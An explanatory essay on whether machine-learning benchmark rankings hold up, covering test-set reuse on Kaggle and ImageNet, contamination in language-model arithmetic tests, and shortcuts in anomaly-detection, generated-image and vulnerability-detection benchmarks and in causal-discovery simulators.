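Kaggle competitions score submissions on two test sets made by the same recipe. The organiser randomly splits the test items into a public part, which gives the leaderboard scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If participants overfit the public items, public scores should be higher than private ones.

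In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a likely cause other than adaptive overfitting. One did not split its data randomly, three had public or private sets of only 90 to 209 items, and one had about 4,000 items from just seven people, which made its effective sample very small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest about 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

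In several of the largest competitions, public and private scores differed by more than a random split should produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions. This suggests slight overfitting, but the gaps were only about 1 point. Even in a competition with 35,247 submissions, public and private scores agreed closely.

This evidence covers only scores. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out rank changes, because chance alone reorders participants with nearly equal scores. When scores are this close, a 1-point effect could decide who wins, even though it doesn't matter for judging whether a method works.

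Tuning within a single project can do more damage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches that pick whichever of a method's settings do best on validation data. About 40% of the searches showed some degree of overtuning, meaning that they ended up with settings that were really worse than ones they had already tried.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that competing models are much alike. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often two of them were both right or both wrong on the same image. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, this would happen with probability

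μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂),

which averages 0.62 over all the pairs. The actual average was 0.85. All 66 models got 27.8% of the images right, and all of them got 4.7% wrong.

Adaptive overfitting requires candidates that get lucky on different test items, because otherwise a developer gains nothing by picking the luckiest one. The coin-flip attack works so well because its 1,000 lists are independent. Two models with a similarity of 0.85 differ on only 15% of images, so if the test set happens to inflate one model's score, it probably inflates the other's too. The comparison between them stays fair even if both scores are too high.

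Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could measure 257,397 models to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, if developers fixed the models in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the models' actual accuracy, guarantees this for only about 550. The 257,397 figure does not account for similarity between models, which raises it about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if some images are also assumed to be easy for every model and mistakes on the rest to be independent. In fact, models also share mistakes on hard images, which should make the real limit higher still. The calculations do not directly cover adaptive choice, for which the paper's theorem needs stronger conditions. However, the models that an automated design search produced for CIFAR-10 were also very similar, with a similarity of 97.5% compared with the roughly 94% that their accuracy alone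 would imply.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds a second explanation. Researchers tend to publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best, and others then build on the published models, so the field unintentionally follows something like the Ladder. Both explanations depend on habits, and a benchmark would have less protection if its entrants used very different methods or automatically submitted thousands of variants.

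### Fresh questions for language models

Language models can also score lower on new items because of contamination, which hardly applied to ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without using language models, and the researchers discarded any whose answer a second person could not reproduce. They also matched the problems to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers.

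The new problems were a good match for the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K, and so cannot have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

Some later models scored lower on the new problems, by about 8 points in the worst case. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral families lost some accuracy, while the leading models of mid-2024, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. For a model scoring near 70%, sampling error on 1,205 problems is about 2.6 points either way, so small drops could be due to chance, but a drop of 8 points is well outside that range.

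Rankings can change when some models lose more points than others. A model that loses 8 points falls behind any rival that started less than 8 points below it and lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a popular public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test problems also tended to drop more (a Spearman correlation of about 0.6), which suggests partial memorisation. But even these models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

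*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark of 240 tasks. Its developers published 160 and kept the other 80 private, setting them aside before anyone could train on the public ones. They scored 18 models on both parts, six of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.88, and scores on the two parts differed by 2.7 points on average.

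A tau of 0.88 means that about 6% of pairs changed places, even though developers had no chance to tune to the public tasks. The choice of tasks alone can therefore be expected to cause roughly this much disagreement on a benchmark of this size. At the default settings, Gemini 4 Argon led GPT-6 Astra by 78.7 to 76.9 on the public tasks, but Astra led by 75.8 to 72.7 on the private tasks, where Claude Opus 5.5 also edged past Argon. The private scores have intervals of 5 to 7 points either side. If the lead had changed like this two years after publication, someone would probably have blamed contamination.

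Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026) reports a tau above 0.9 between rankings on original and reworded questions, over 264,761 rewordings, which means that fewer than one pair in twenty changed places. This is a weaker check than GSM1k, because a reworded question keeps its answer and a model that has memorised the original may still recognise it. A stable order can also hide large differences between models. Two models that both scored 100% differed about fortyfold in sensitivity to wording.

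### What changes with the recipe

A fresh test set made by the same recipe can rule out that a method ranks high only because its developers trained it on the old items or selected it for its score on them. The comparison becomes more precise with more new items. With 10,000 items and two methods whose results differ on 15% of them, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the new set would easily expose a false lead of 2 points.

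But both test sets share any quirks of the recipe. If a detector of generated images relies on a shortcut, such as the file format that one image generator happens to use, it will do just as well on new images from that generator, and the ranking will survive. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a quirk of this kind by keeping the images and collecting better labels. Among the weaker half of models, accuracy on the old labels closely tracked accuracy on the new ones. Among later models the link weakened, and some models' predictions matched the new labels better than the old labels did. Further gains on the old labels had become a poor guide to progress. Testing on new photographs labelled by the old procedure might never have revealed this.

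Researchers have also changed how the images are selected. ImageNet's workers looked at each photograph before accepting it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt instead chose images for the same classes by caption alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on these images, which Shirali and Hardt attribute to the workers' preference for typical, simple pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the models' ranking again stayed stable.

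ImageNot departs further from ImageNet, matching only its scale and number of classes (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024). Salaudeen and Hardt took the images from a noisy web crawl and, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, selected them only by how well the surrounding captions matched. The six ImageNet-era designs they compared kept the same order after retraining on ImageNot, which would happen once in 720 times if the two rankings were unrelated. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also close to its size on ImageNet. However, each of the six had been a recognised advance, so their order was probably easier to reproduce than that of near-equal rivals would be.

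Safety tests for language models gave a very different result. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared an existing leaderboard with new tests that a language model wrote from outside sources, such as Wikipedia and records of real AI incidents. They kept the questions on which models disagreed most. They also generated each test three times, which shows how closely rankings from repeated runs of the new recipe agree, a comparison most replications lack. In the table below, the middle column covers their larger panel, and the last column gives Kendall's tau for the 14 models whose scores appear in their main tables.

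| What the test measures | Tau between two runs of the new recipe | Tau between the old test and the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Not inventing facts | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Protecting private data | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.93 | 0.11 |

For invented facts, the old ranking agrees with the new one about as well as repeated rankings from the new recipe agree with each other, so there is no sign of a real change. For harmful requests, the new recipe gives nearly the same order every time, but that order is almost uncorrelated with the old one (−0.016 on the larger panel). Qwen3.5-27B rose from 14th to 3rd among the 14 models, and Phi-4 fell from 2nd to 7th.

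Deniz and colleagues trace most of this to the old safety score, which averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that check its output for harmful language. A model that refuses a lot can do well on one kind and badly on the other. With the seven refusal tests alone, tau rises to 0.67. They argue that other safety leaderboards have the same problem, but their evidence is thin. On HELM Safety, a separate leaderboard, the full average agreed with the new test slightly better than the refusal tests did (0.60 versus 0.51, with only ten models). The tau of 0.67 is also still well below 0.93, so mixing two kinds of test is not the whole explanation. The privacy results suggest another part of it. GPT-5 leaked private data in none of the tests framed as database queries, but in 93.4% of those that asked it to paraphrase a document. The privacy ranking therefore depends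 on which kinds of request the recipe includes.

Paul's other comparisons are between benchmarks and their harder successors. The top score fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, but the ranking held. The top score on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, fell from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third, which left hardly any ranking to compare. Agreement between two test sets made by the same recipe could not have predicted which of these outcomes would occur, because such a test never varies the recipe.

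## How do methods come to depend on the quirks of a benchmark?

Training adjusts a method until it predicts the labels in the training set, using whatever features do this best. Suppose that in a benchmark for detecting generated images, every photograph has a faint border left by the scanner and no generated image has one. A detector that relies on the border will make almost no mistakes. Training does not distinguish the border from the traces that image generators leave, and the border is probably easier to learn. When the developer compares several versions of the detector on held-out images from the same benchmark, the version that relies most on the border scores highest, even though nobody has cheated or looked at the test items.

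A fresh sample from the same source would not expose this shortcut, because the new photographs would have borders too.

### When a shortcut reverses the order

Suppose method A solves 95% of the items that carry a shortcut and 40% of the rest, while method B solves 80% and 70%. If a share s of all items carries the shortcut, their accuracies in per cent are

A: 95s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 55s

B: 80s + 70(1 − s) = 70 + 10s.

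Suppose method A scores 95% on items that contain a shortcut to the answer and 40% on items that don't, while method B scores 80% and 70%. On an open benchmark where 90% of items contain the shortcut, A leads by 89.5% to 79%. On a stress test where only 20% do, B leads by 72% to 51%. If s is the share of items with the shortcut, the two methods tie when 40 + 55s = 70 + 10s, so A leads only when more than two thirds of the items contain it.

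A second test set of 1,000 items from the benchmark's source would again have a share s close to 90%, with a standard error of about 1 point. A's lead changes by only 0.45 points for each point of s, so new test sets from that source would keep showing a lead of about 10.5 points.

A's 40% is worse than random guessing on a task with two possible answers. This is plausible because a detector that has learned to treat a missing border as a sign that an image was generated will misclassify every photograph without a border.

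The ranking changes only if methods depend on the shortcut to different degrees. If B solved 80% of the items that contain the shortcut and 25% of the rest, it would lose 55 points without the shortcut, just as A does, and A would stay 15 points ahead on any mix of the two kinds of item. A shortcut can make every score on a leaderboard far too high without changing the ranking. In the three cases below, the evidence that scores were misleading is much stronger than the evidence about the ranking.

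### Anomalies in time series

Engineers who monitor a machine or a computer system record measurements such as response time at regular intervals. An anomaly detector reads this time series and scores each point by how unusual it looks. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the field's most popular test sets, from Yahoo, NASA, the company Numenta and a collection called OMNI. They named four flaws:

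- Triviality: many anomalies are so obvious that one line of simple code finds them. In about half of the NASA cases, the values change by orders of magnitude.
- Unrealistic density: in some NASA series, one continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data, although real faults are rare.
- Wrong labels: a record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a wave of street protests. A detector that found only those events would have scored zero.
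- Run-to-failure bias: recordings often end when a machine breaks down, so many anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA data lie near the end. A program that always flags the last point would often be right.

To test for triviality, Wu and Keogh allowed themselves one line of MATLAB code with only basic operations such as means and differences. For a series x, their main rule flags point t if

|x(t) − x(t−1)| > u·m(t) + c·d(t) + b,

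where m(t) and d(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps in a window of k points, u is 0 or 1, and b and c are constants. This rule, or the same rule without the absolute value, solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series (86.1%). For 193 of them, a constant threshold on the jump was enough.

Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best k, c and b separately for each series. A real detector has to set its threshold without labels, so 86.1% is not comparable with a published detector's score. But the result shows that the anomaly in most of these series is just a large jump. Doing well on them is little evidence that a complicated neural network can find anything subtler.

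Of the four flaws, run-to-failure bias is the clearest example of a shortcut, because a point's position in the recording is not necessarily connected to a fault. A large jump is often a real sign of a fault, but a benchmark whose anomalies are mostly large jumps still favours detectors that specialise in them.

Point adjustment, the usual scoring rule, made matters worse. It counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it. *TimeSeriesBench* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2024) defends the basic idea because an operator needs only one alarm per incident. But one lucky hit in a long stretch counts as hundreds of correctly detected points, while each false alarm counts as only one error.

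Suppose a series has 2,000 points, of which 100 form a single anomaly, and a program flags 2% of the points at random. On average it flags 2 anomalous points and 38 normal ones. The usual measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous points that the program flags). It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of anomalous points flagged, FP the number of normal points flagged and FN the number of anomalous points missed. Without adjustment, the program's F1 is about 0.03. But the program has an 87% chance of flagging at least one anomalous point, and adjustment then counts all 100 as found. With 38 false alarms, its adjusted F1 is 200/238, or 0.84.

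Si and colleagues keep the adjustment but count a stretch of k points as only ln(k + e) points, where e is about 2.72. The 100-point anomaly then counts as 4.6 points. If each false alarm still counts as one point, the random program's F1 falls to about 0.20.

The ranking of detectors also changes from one benchmark to another. Wu and Keogh built the UCR anomaly archive to replace the old benchmarks, and each of its series has exactly one anomaly. They confirmed some anomalies with separate evidence, such as an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time, and inserted others into clean data. Si and colleagues ran 14 learning-based detectors on both Yahoo and UCR, training each detector separately for each series. The mean F1 was 0.58 on Yahoo and 0.39 on UCR, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.50. TFAD fell from second to ninth place, while LSTMAD-α, which predicts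 the next values with a recurrent neural network, rose from ninth to second. Yahoo's flaws may not be the only reason, because its anomalies are mostly single unusual points, while many of UCR's are unusual patterns, which require a different ability to detect.

Liu and Paparrizos's TSB-AD benchmark (2024) is a more thorough attempt at repair. Its developers corrected inconsistent labels and unrealistic distributions of anomalies. *PaAno+* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 350 test series with one variable and 180 with several, that the training part of each series contains only normal data, and that the scoring excludes point adjustment. In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) compared their own detector with 48 existing ones on TSB-AD. The table gives some of these detectors' scores on VUS-PR, the benchmark's main measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on a threshold.

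| Detector | Kind | Parameters | One variable | Several variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaAno | small convolutional network | 0.3 million | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| PCA | classical statistics | – | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| KAN-AD | small neural network | under 0.1 million | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | large pretrained model | 109.6 million | 0.39 | – |
| DeepAnT | small convolutional network | under 0.1 million | 0.34 | 0.31 |
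| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 4.8 million | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| DCdetector | Transformer | 0.8 million | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), a decades-old technique, finds a few basic patterns whose combinations reproduce most of the normal data, then flags whatever they reproduce badly. On series with one variable, where PCA works on short windows of the data, only PaAno beat it. Anomaly Transformer and DCdetector had an AUC of 0.50 on these series, no better than chance.

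*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) also found that a linear regression predicting each value from past ones consistently beat recent deep detectors across a wide range of benchmarks, using a small fraction of the computation. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) notes that several research groups found that simpler methods performed better after correcting the scoring and using only the least problematic benchmarks.

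Neural networks can work for this task. The top method in the table is one, although its lead comes from its own developers' experiments. The evidence suggests that large, elaborate networks have not performed well enough to justify their complexity. In this field, correcting the benchmarks and the scoring changed both the scores and the ranking, and some celebrated designs ended up near the bottom.

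### Compression and size in GenImage

Wu and Keogh illustrated why a one-line solution should worry people by imagining a program that tells two mosquito species apart only because one set of pictures is saved as JPEGs and the other as GIFs. A few years later, in *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found almost exactly this problem in GenImage, a large benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images. Its photographs come from ImageNet and are stored as JPEGs, which save space by discarding detail and leave faint traces in the pixels. Its generated images are stored as PNGs, which keep every pixel intact. A program could have labelled every image correctly by reading only the file type.

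Image size also indicated whether an image was real or generated. The eight generators in GenImage produce square images of four fixed sizes, from 128 × 128 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, while the photographs vary in size and are mostly around 450 pixels on each side. Many detectors first resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on how much the image was resized.

Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on photographs and images from one generator at a time, then compressed the generated test images. Even light compression made the detectors label many of them as photographs, and accuracy averaged over all generators was 53.9%, close to chance. Compression could have caused these errors by destroying real traces of generation, so they also compressed previously uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A detector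 trained on images from the generator Midjourney labelled 80.4% of these photographs as real before compression, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. The detector was therefore treating compression itself as evidence that an image was real.

In tests of image size using only photographs, a detector trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN classified most photographs correctly but made more mistakes on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector, trained on 1,024-pixel images, did worse on large photographs.

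Grommelt and colleagues then removed both shortcuts from the training data for three generators with 512-pixel images. They kept only photographs of about that size and one compression level, and compressed the generated images to match. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across all eight generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a Transformer-based classifier.

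GenImage's standard test trains a detector on one generator and evaluates it on all of them, and a cue such as "512 pixels means generated" fails on generators with other image sizes. Removing this shortcut raised the scores because detectors then had to learn traces that different generators share. But scores fell where the shortcut had helped. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on Wukong images, which are the same size.

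These results give little evidence about whether cleaning the data changes how detectors rank. Grommelt and colleagues retrained only two designs, and Swin-T led ResNet50 by 2.4 points before the cleaning and 3.1 points after it. However, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the training generator, the plain Swin-T rose from 74.9% to 86.8%, ahead of GenDet, a specialised detector that had led with 81.6%. This does not show that Swin-T is the better design, because GenDet was not trained on the cleaned data. But cleaning the data did move a detector further up the leaderboard than a specialised design had.

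Five other datasets that Grommelt and colleagues examined had similar differences in compression between real and generated images. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) checked for the effect by separating datasets with compressed photographs from those with uncompressed ones. Its own detector was unaffected, but some leading detectors were less consistent. Such differences in how much detectors depend on compression can reverse their ranking. *Time Step Generating* (2024) retested its detector on images from three GenImage generators after selecting them by JPEG quality, and accuracy stayed high. This ruled out compression as a shortcut but not image size, which the selection did not control for.

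In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) still include GenImage among nineteen public datasets for testing their company's detector, although they acknowledge that compression and resolution confound its results. The shortcut matters for images that circulate online, because social media platforms compress and resize real and generated images alike.

### Copies and wrong labels in vulnerable code

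A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. In many benchmarks, a model must decide whether a single function, a short self-contained piece of a program, is vulnerable. Developers of the large benchmarks labelled the functions automatically by finding updates that fixed a security flaw and marking every function those updates changed as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy up other code in the same update.

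Some vulnerability-detection benchmarks automatically label a function as vulnerable if a security update changed it. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier manual check of such labels by Chen and colleagues, which found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular benchmark, were vulnerable. In the best of the automatically labelled benchmarks, the figure was 60%. If the same mistaken rule labels both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by learning which functions security updates tend to change.

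Duplicates made the scores even less trustworthy. Exact copies of functions in the training set made up 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% in CVEfixes, another benchmark. Developers had also split the data at random, so a model could train on later code and be tested on earlier code, or train on half of an update and be tested on the other half.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. They removed copies, put the newest updates in the test set, and labelled a function vulnerable only under stricter rules, such as requiring it to be the only function that a security update changed. Their two labelling rules were right 86% and 92% of the time. When they trained StarCoder2, a language model for code, on BigVul, its F1 was 68.3% on BigVul's test set but 3.1% on PrimeVul's. Retraining on PrimeVul raised the latter to only 18.1%, so poor training data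 alone does not explain most of the loss.

F1 also falls when positive items are rarer, even if the detector is unchanged. Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, so part of the drop in F1 reflects their rarity. StarCoder2's accuracy, by contrast, was slightly higher on PrimeVul after retraining (97.0%) than on BigVul (96.2%). But a program that calls every PrimeVul function safe would get 97.3%, more than any of the five open models that Ding and colleagues tested.

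They also introduced a stricter test that pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version. The two share at least 80% of their text, and a model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the repaired one. The table shows the results, in per cent, for models trained and tested on items from the same dataset.

| Model | F1, BigVul | F1, PrimeVul | Pairs correct, BigVul | Pairs correct, PrimeVul |
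|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 19.6 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 21.4 | 39.6 | 1.6 |
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 19.7 | 25.0 | 1.1 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 1.8 |

By F1, the order of the five models almost reverses between the two datasets, with a Spearman's rho of −0.7. By the number of pairs classified correctly, rho is 0.5 and CodeGen2.5 leads on both. Both correlations are weak evidence, because with five models, unrelated rankings give a rho at least as far from zero as −0.7 about 23% of the time. On PrimeVul's 564 test pairs, the best model got 17 right and the worst got 6. The scores clearly collapsed, but the order on PrimeVul is mostly a floor effect.

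Scores on PrimeVul pairs are still low. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on 200 pairs. The models got between 7% and 18% right. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, tested five systems that look up related vulnerabilities before answering, running each on the same set of open models. The best combination of system and model got 22% of PrimeVul pairs right. One system, VulTriage, had reported 34% with GPT-4o but averaged 12% with the five open models that produced usable answers for every system. Kaniewski and colleagues concluded that the systems' published ranking did not hold when they were tested under the same conditions.

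The choice of score can also change the ranking of methods on the same data. If a model flags each function as vulnerable with probability p, regardless of its code, it gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and exactly backwards with the same probability. Flipping a coin (p = 0.5) therefore gets 25% of pairs right. A model that flags every function gets no pairs right, but its F1 is 0.67 if half the functions are vulnerable. Kaniewski and colleagues found that one combination had an F1 of 0.67 but got 0% of pairs right, because it called almost every function vulnerable.

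Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern across seven models and six sets of pairs. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with how often it got the pair right. GPT-5.2 had or tied for the highest F1 on five of the six sets but never ranked above fifth on pairs. To correct for guessing, they subtracted the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones, so a model that flags functions at random scores zero on average, whatever its flag rate. For 37 of the 68 models in their wider comparison, this score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

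AI can find vulnerabilities despite these low scores. *SoK*, a review of published evidence by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), found that AI agents had discovered, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human help by October 2025. These agents work on whole programs and can run the code to check a suspicion. Ding and colleagues point out that a single function often does not contain enough information to judge whether it is safe, because that may depend on checks elsewhere in the program. PrimeVul removed many of the old shortcuts but kept the task of judging single functions, which even an expert might be unable to do from the text provided.

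### Three tests for a shortcut

The easiest test is a trivial baseline, such as a program that always gives the same answer, flags the last point or applies one simple rule. If it scores near the top of the leaderboard, a high score is weak evidence of skill. In *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), 79 of the 100 images are fake, so a program that always answers "fake" has an accuracy of 79% and an F1 of 0.88, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Deshmukh and colleagues rank detectors mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between answers and labels and is zero for this program. A similar baseline in causal discovery, where methods try to infer which variables influence which, is to sort the variables by their variance, because some data-generating programs make variance grow from causes to effects.

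Another test trains a model on a part of the input that should not be enough to solve the task. For images, this could be the file size or a strip of background. For code, Cichoń and Dmitruk used word statistics, which ignore how a program works. On pairs of matched length, a simple model using only these statistics gave the vulnerable function the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used a language model's internal activations reached 78%, but its signal followed the code that repairs add, so it may partly have learned to recognise a repair, such as an extra check, rather than whether the function was safe. *Reva* (2026) uses a similar classifier as a detector and reports about 66% accuracy on single PrimeVul functions in cross-validation. Such a figure is easier to interpret next to the score of a model that uses only word statistics.

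A partial-input model can show that part of the data predicts the label, but not that the methods on the leaderboard use that part. To test whether they do, the evaluator has to remove the suspected feature, or add it where it does not belong, and run the same methods again. The change may also damage information that a method legitimately needs, so the evaluator needs a control such as the compressed photographs of faces. Retraining on cleaned data instead tests whether the method can learn the task without the shortcut.

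It is most useful to report each method's accuracy separately on items with and without the feature. Method A scores 95 with the feature and 40 without it, while B scores 80 and 70. Readers can use these scores to calculate which method ranks higher for any mix of items. They cannot do this with an overall score on the open benchmark, however many items it covers. Even separate scores cover only a feature that somebody has thought to test. For example, after matching compression and size, Grommelt and colleagues warned that detectors might still learn the difference in style between ImageNet photographs and the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion.

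## How can the program that generates the data decide which method wins?

The shortcuts in GenImage and BigVul came from how people collected, stored and labelled the items. In causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables cause which, a program usually generates the whole test set. Researchers have traced several shortcuts in causal discovery benchmarks to the program's settings, so the field is an unusually clear example of how a generator can favour one method over another.

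A health researcher might have records of exercise, weight and blood pressure for thousands of people and want to know whether exercise affects blood pressure directly, only through weight, or not at all. An experiment could settle this but is often expensive or unethical, so causal discovery methods are used to infer the answer from the records alone. Scoring such a method requires data in which the causal relationships are known. Few real datasets qualify, so most benchmarks in the field are simulated.

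### The usual simulator

The right answer in these benchmarks is a causal graph, which has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, so researchers call it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The data come from an additive noise model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus its own independent random noise. In the linear version,

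Xⱼ = Σ wᵢⱼXᵢ + Nⱼ,

where the sum runs over the direct causes of Xⱼ, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ, and Nⱼ is the noise. The simulator works in four steps:

1. It draws a random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of variables has the same chance of a link, while in a scale-free graph a few variables have very many links. The program then puts the variables in an order and points every arrow forward.
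2. It chooses the shape and strength of each variable's noise.
3. It draws a random weight for each arrow.
4. It generates observations by computing causes before effects.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) used settings that resemble common choices in the field. The graphs had 10, 30 or 50 variables and two or four times as many arrows as variables, and each dataset had 1,000 observations. The weights were between 0.5 and 2 in size, with a random sign, and the standard deviation of the noise was either 1 or a random number between 0.5 and 2.

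A method receives the observations and returns a graph. The simplest score, the structural Hamming distance, counts the arrows that need adding, deleting or reversing to get the true graph. Another, the structural intervention distance, measures how often the graph leads to wrong predictions about the effect of changing a variable.

Observations can't always identify the whole graph. If exercise affects weight, which affects blood pressure, and the model is linear with Gaussian noise, then the reversed chain, from blood pressure to weight to exercise, can fit the data equally well. Graphs that imply the same independences among the variables form a Markov equivalence class. In the linear Gaussian case, without further knowledge about the noise, the data can identify the class but not the graph within it.

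It was therefore surprising that NOTEARS, a method published in 2018, recovered almost the exact graph in simulations of this kind. NOTEARS treats the weights as continuous numbers and adjusts them to reduce the squared error of the predictions, under a constraint that rules out loops. It inspired many successors, including GOLEM, which maximises a likelihood instead.

### Squared error depends on the units

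A two-variable example explains much of the surprise. Suppose A causes B through B = 1.5A + N, where A and N each have a variance of 1. The variance of B is then 1.5² + 1 = 3.25.

In this example, choosing the model with the lower total squared error gives the correct causal direction, which is from A to B. The model in which A causes B has nothing to predict A from, which leaves an error of 1, and predicting B from A leaves another 1, for a total of 2.0. In the reverse model, B has an error of 3.25, and predicting A from B leaves 1 − 1.5²/3.25, or 0.31, for a total of 3.56.

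If someone records A in units a tenth of the size, every value becomes ten times larger and A's variance becomes 100. The right arrow then has an error of 100 + 1 = 101 and the wrong one has an error of 3.25 + 30.8, or about 34, so the wrong arrow wins although only the units have changed. If the researcher standardises both variables, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, each arrow has an error of 1.31 and the two tie.

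The general rule is short. If the correlation between the variables is ρ, predicting the effect from the cause removes a share ρ² of the effect's variance. The total error is therefore

Var(A) + Var(B) − ρ² × (variance of the supposed effect),

which is smallest when the variable with the larger variance is the effect. With two variables, squared error always points the arrow from the smaller variance to the larger one.

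Using the same unit for both variables doesn't solve the problem. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

### Sorting variables by variance

Reisach and colleagues introduced varsortability to measure how far the order of the variances agrees with the causal order:

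v = Σₖ Σ₍ᵢ→ⱼ₎ inc(Var(Xᵢ), Var(Xⱼ)) / Σₖ Σ₍ᵢ→ⱼ₎ 1.

For each length k, the inner sums run over the pairs with a path of k arrows from Xᵢ to Xⱼ. The function inc is 1 if Xᵢ has the smaller variance, 1/2 if the variances are equal, and 0 otherwise. An overall value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means it is no better than guessing.

If we extend the example above with C = 0.5B + noise, again with a noise variance of 1, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 3.25 and 1.81. Sorting by increasing variance correctly puts A before B and C, but it puts B after its effect C, so v = 2/3.

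The usual simulator produces much higher varsortability because each variable inherits variance from everything upstream and adds its own noise. Two thirds of the weights are larger than 1 in absolute value, and with such a weight, an effect with no other link to its cause must have a larger variance than the cause. With a smaller weight, the added noise is often enough to make the effect's variance larger anyway. If the cause has no causes of its own, the effect has the larger variance more than 93% of the time. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in all of the linear settings that Reisach and colleagues simulated.

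They then built a baseline that finds the causal order only by sorting the variables by variance. It regresses each variable on those before it, with a penalty that removes weak links. On the raw data, this baseline matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. On standardised data, all the variances are equal, so the baseline can only order the variables at random, and NOTEARS also performed far worse. So did the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances. The version that allows unequal variances improved but still recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. Methods that don't depend on scale, such as DirectLiNGAM and the PC algorithm, don't benefit from differences in variance, so standardising the data doesn't hurt them.

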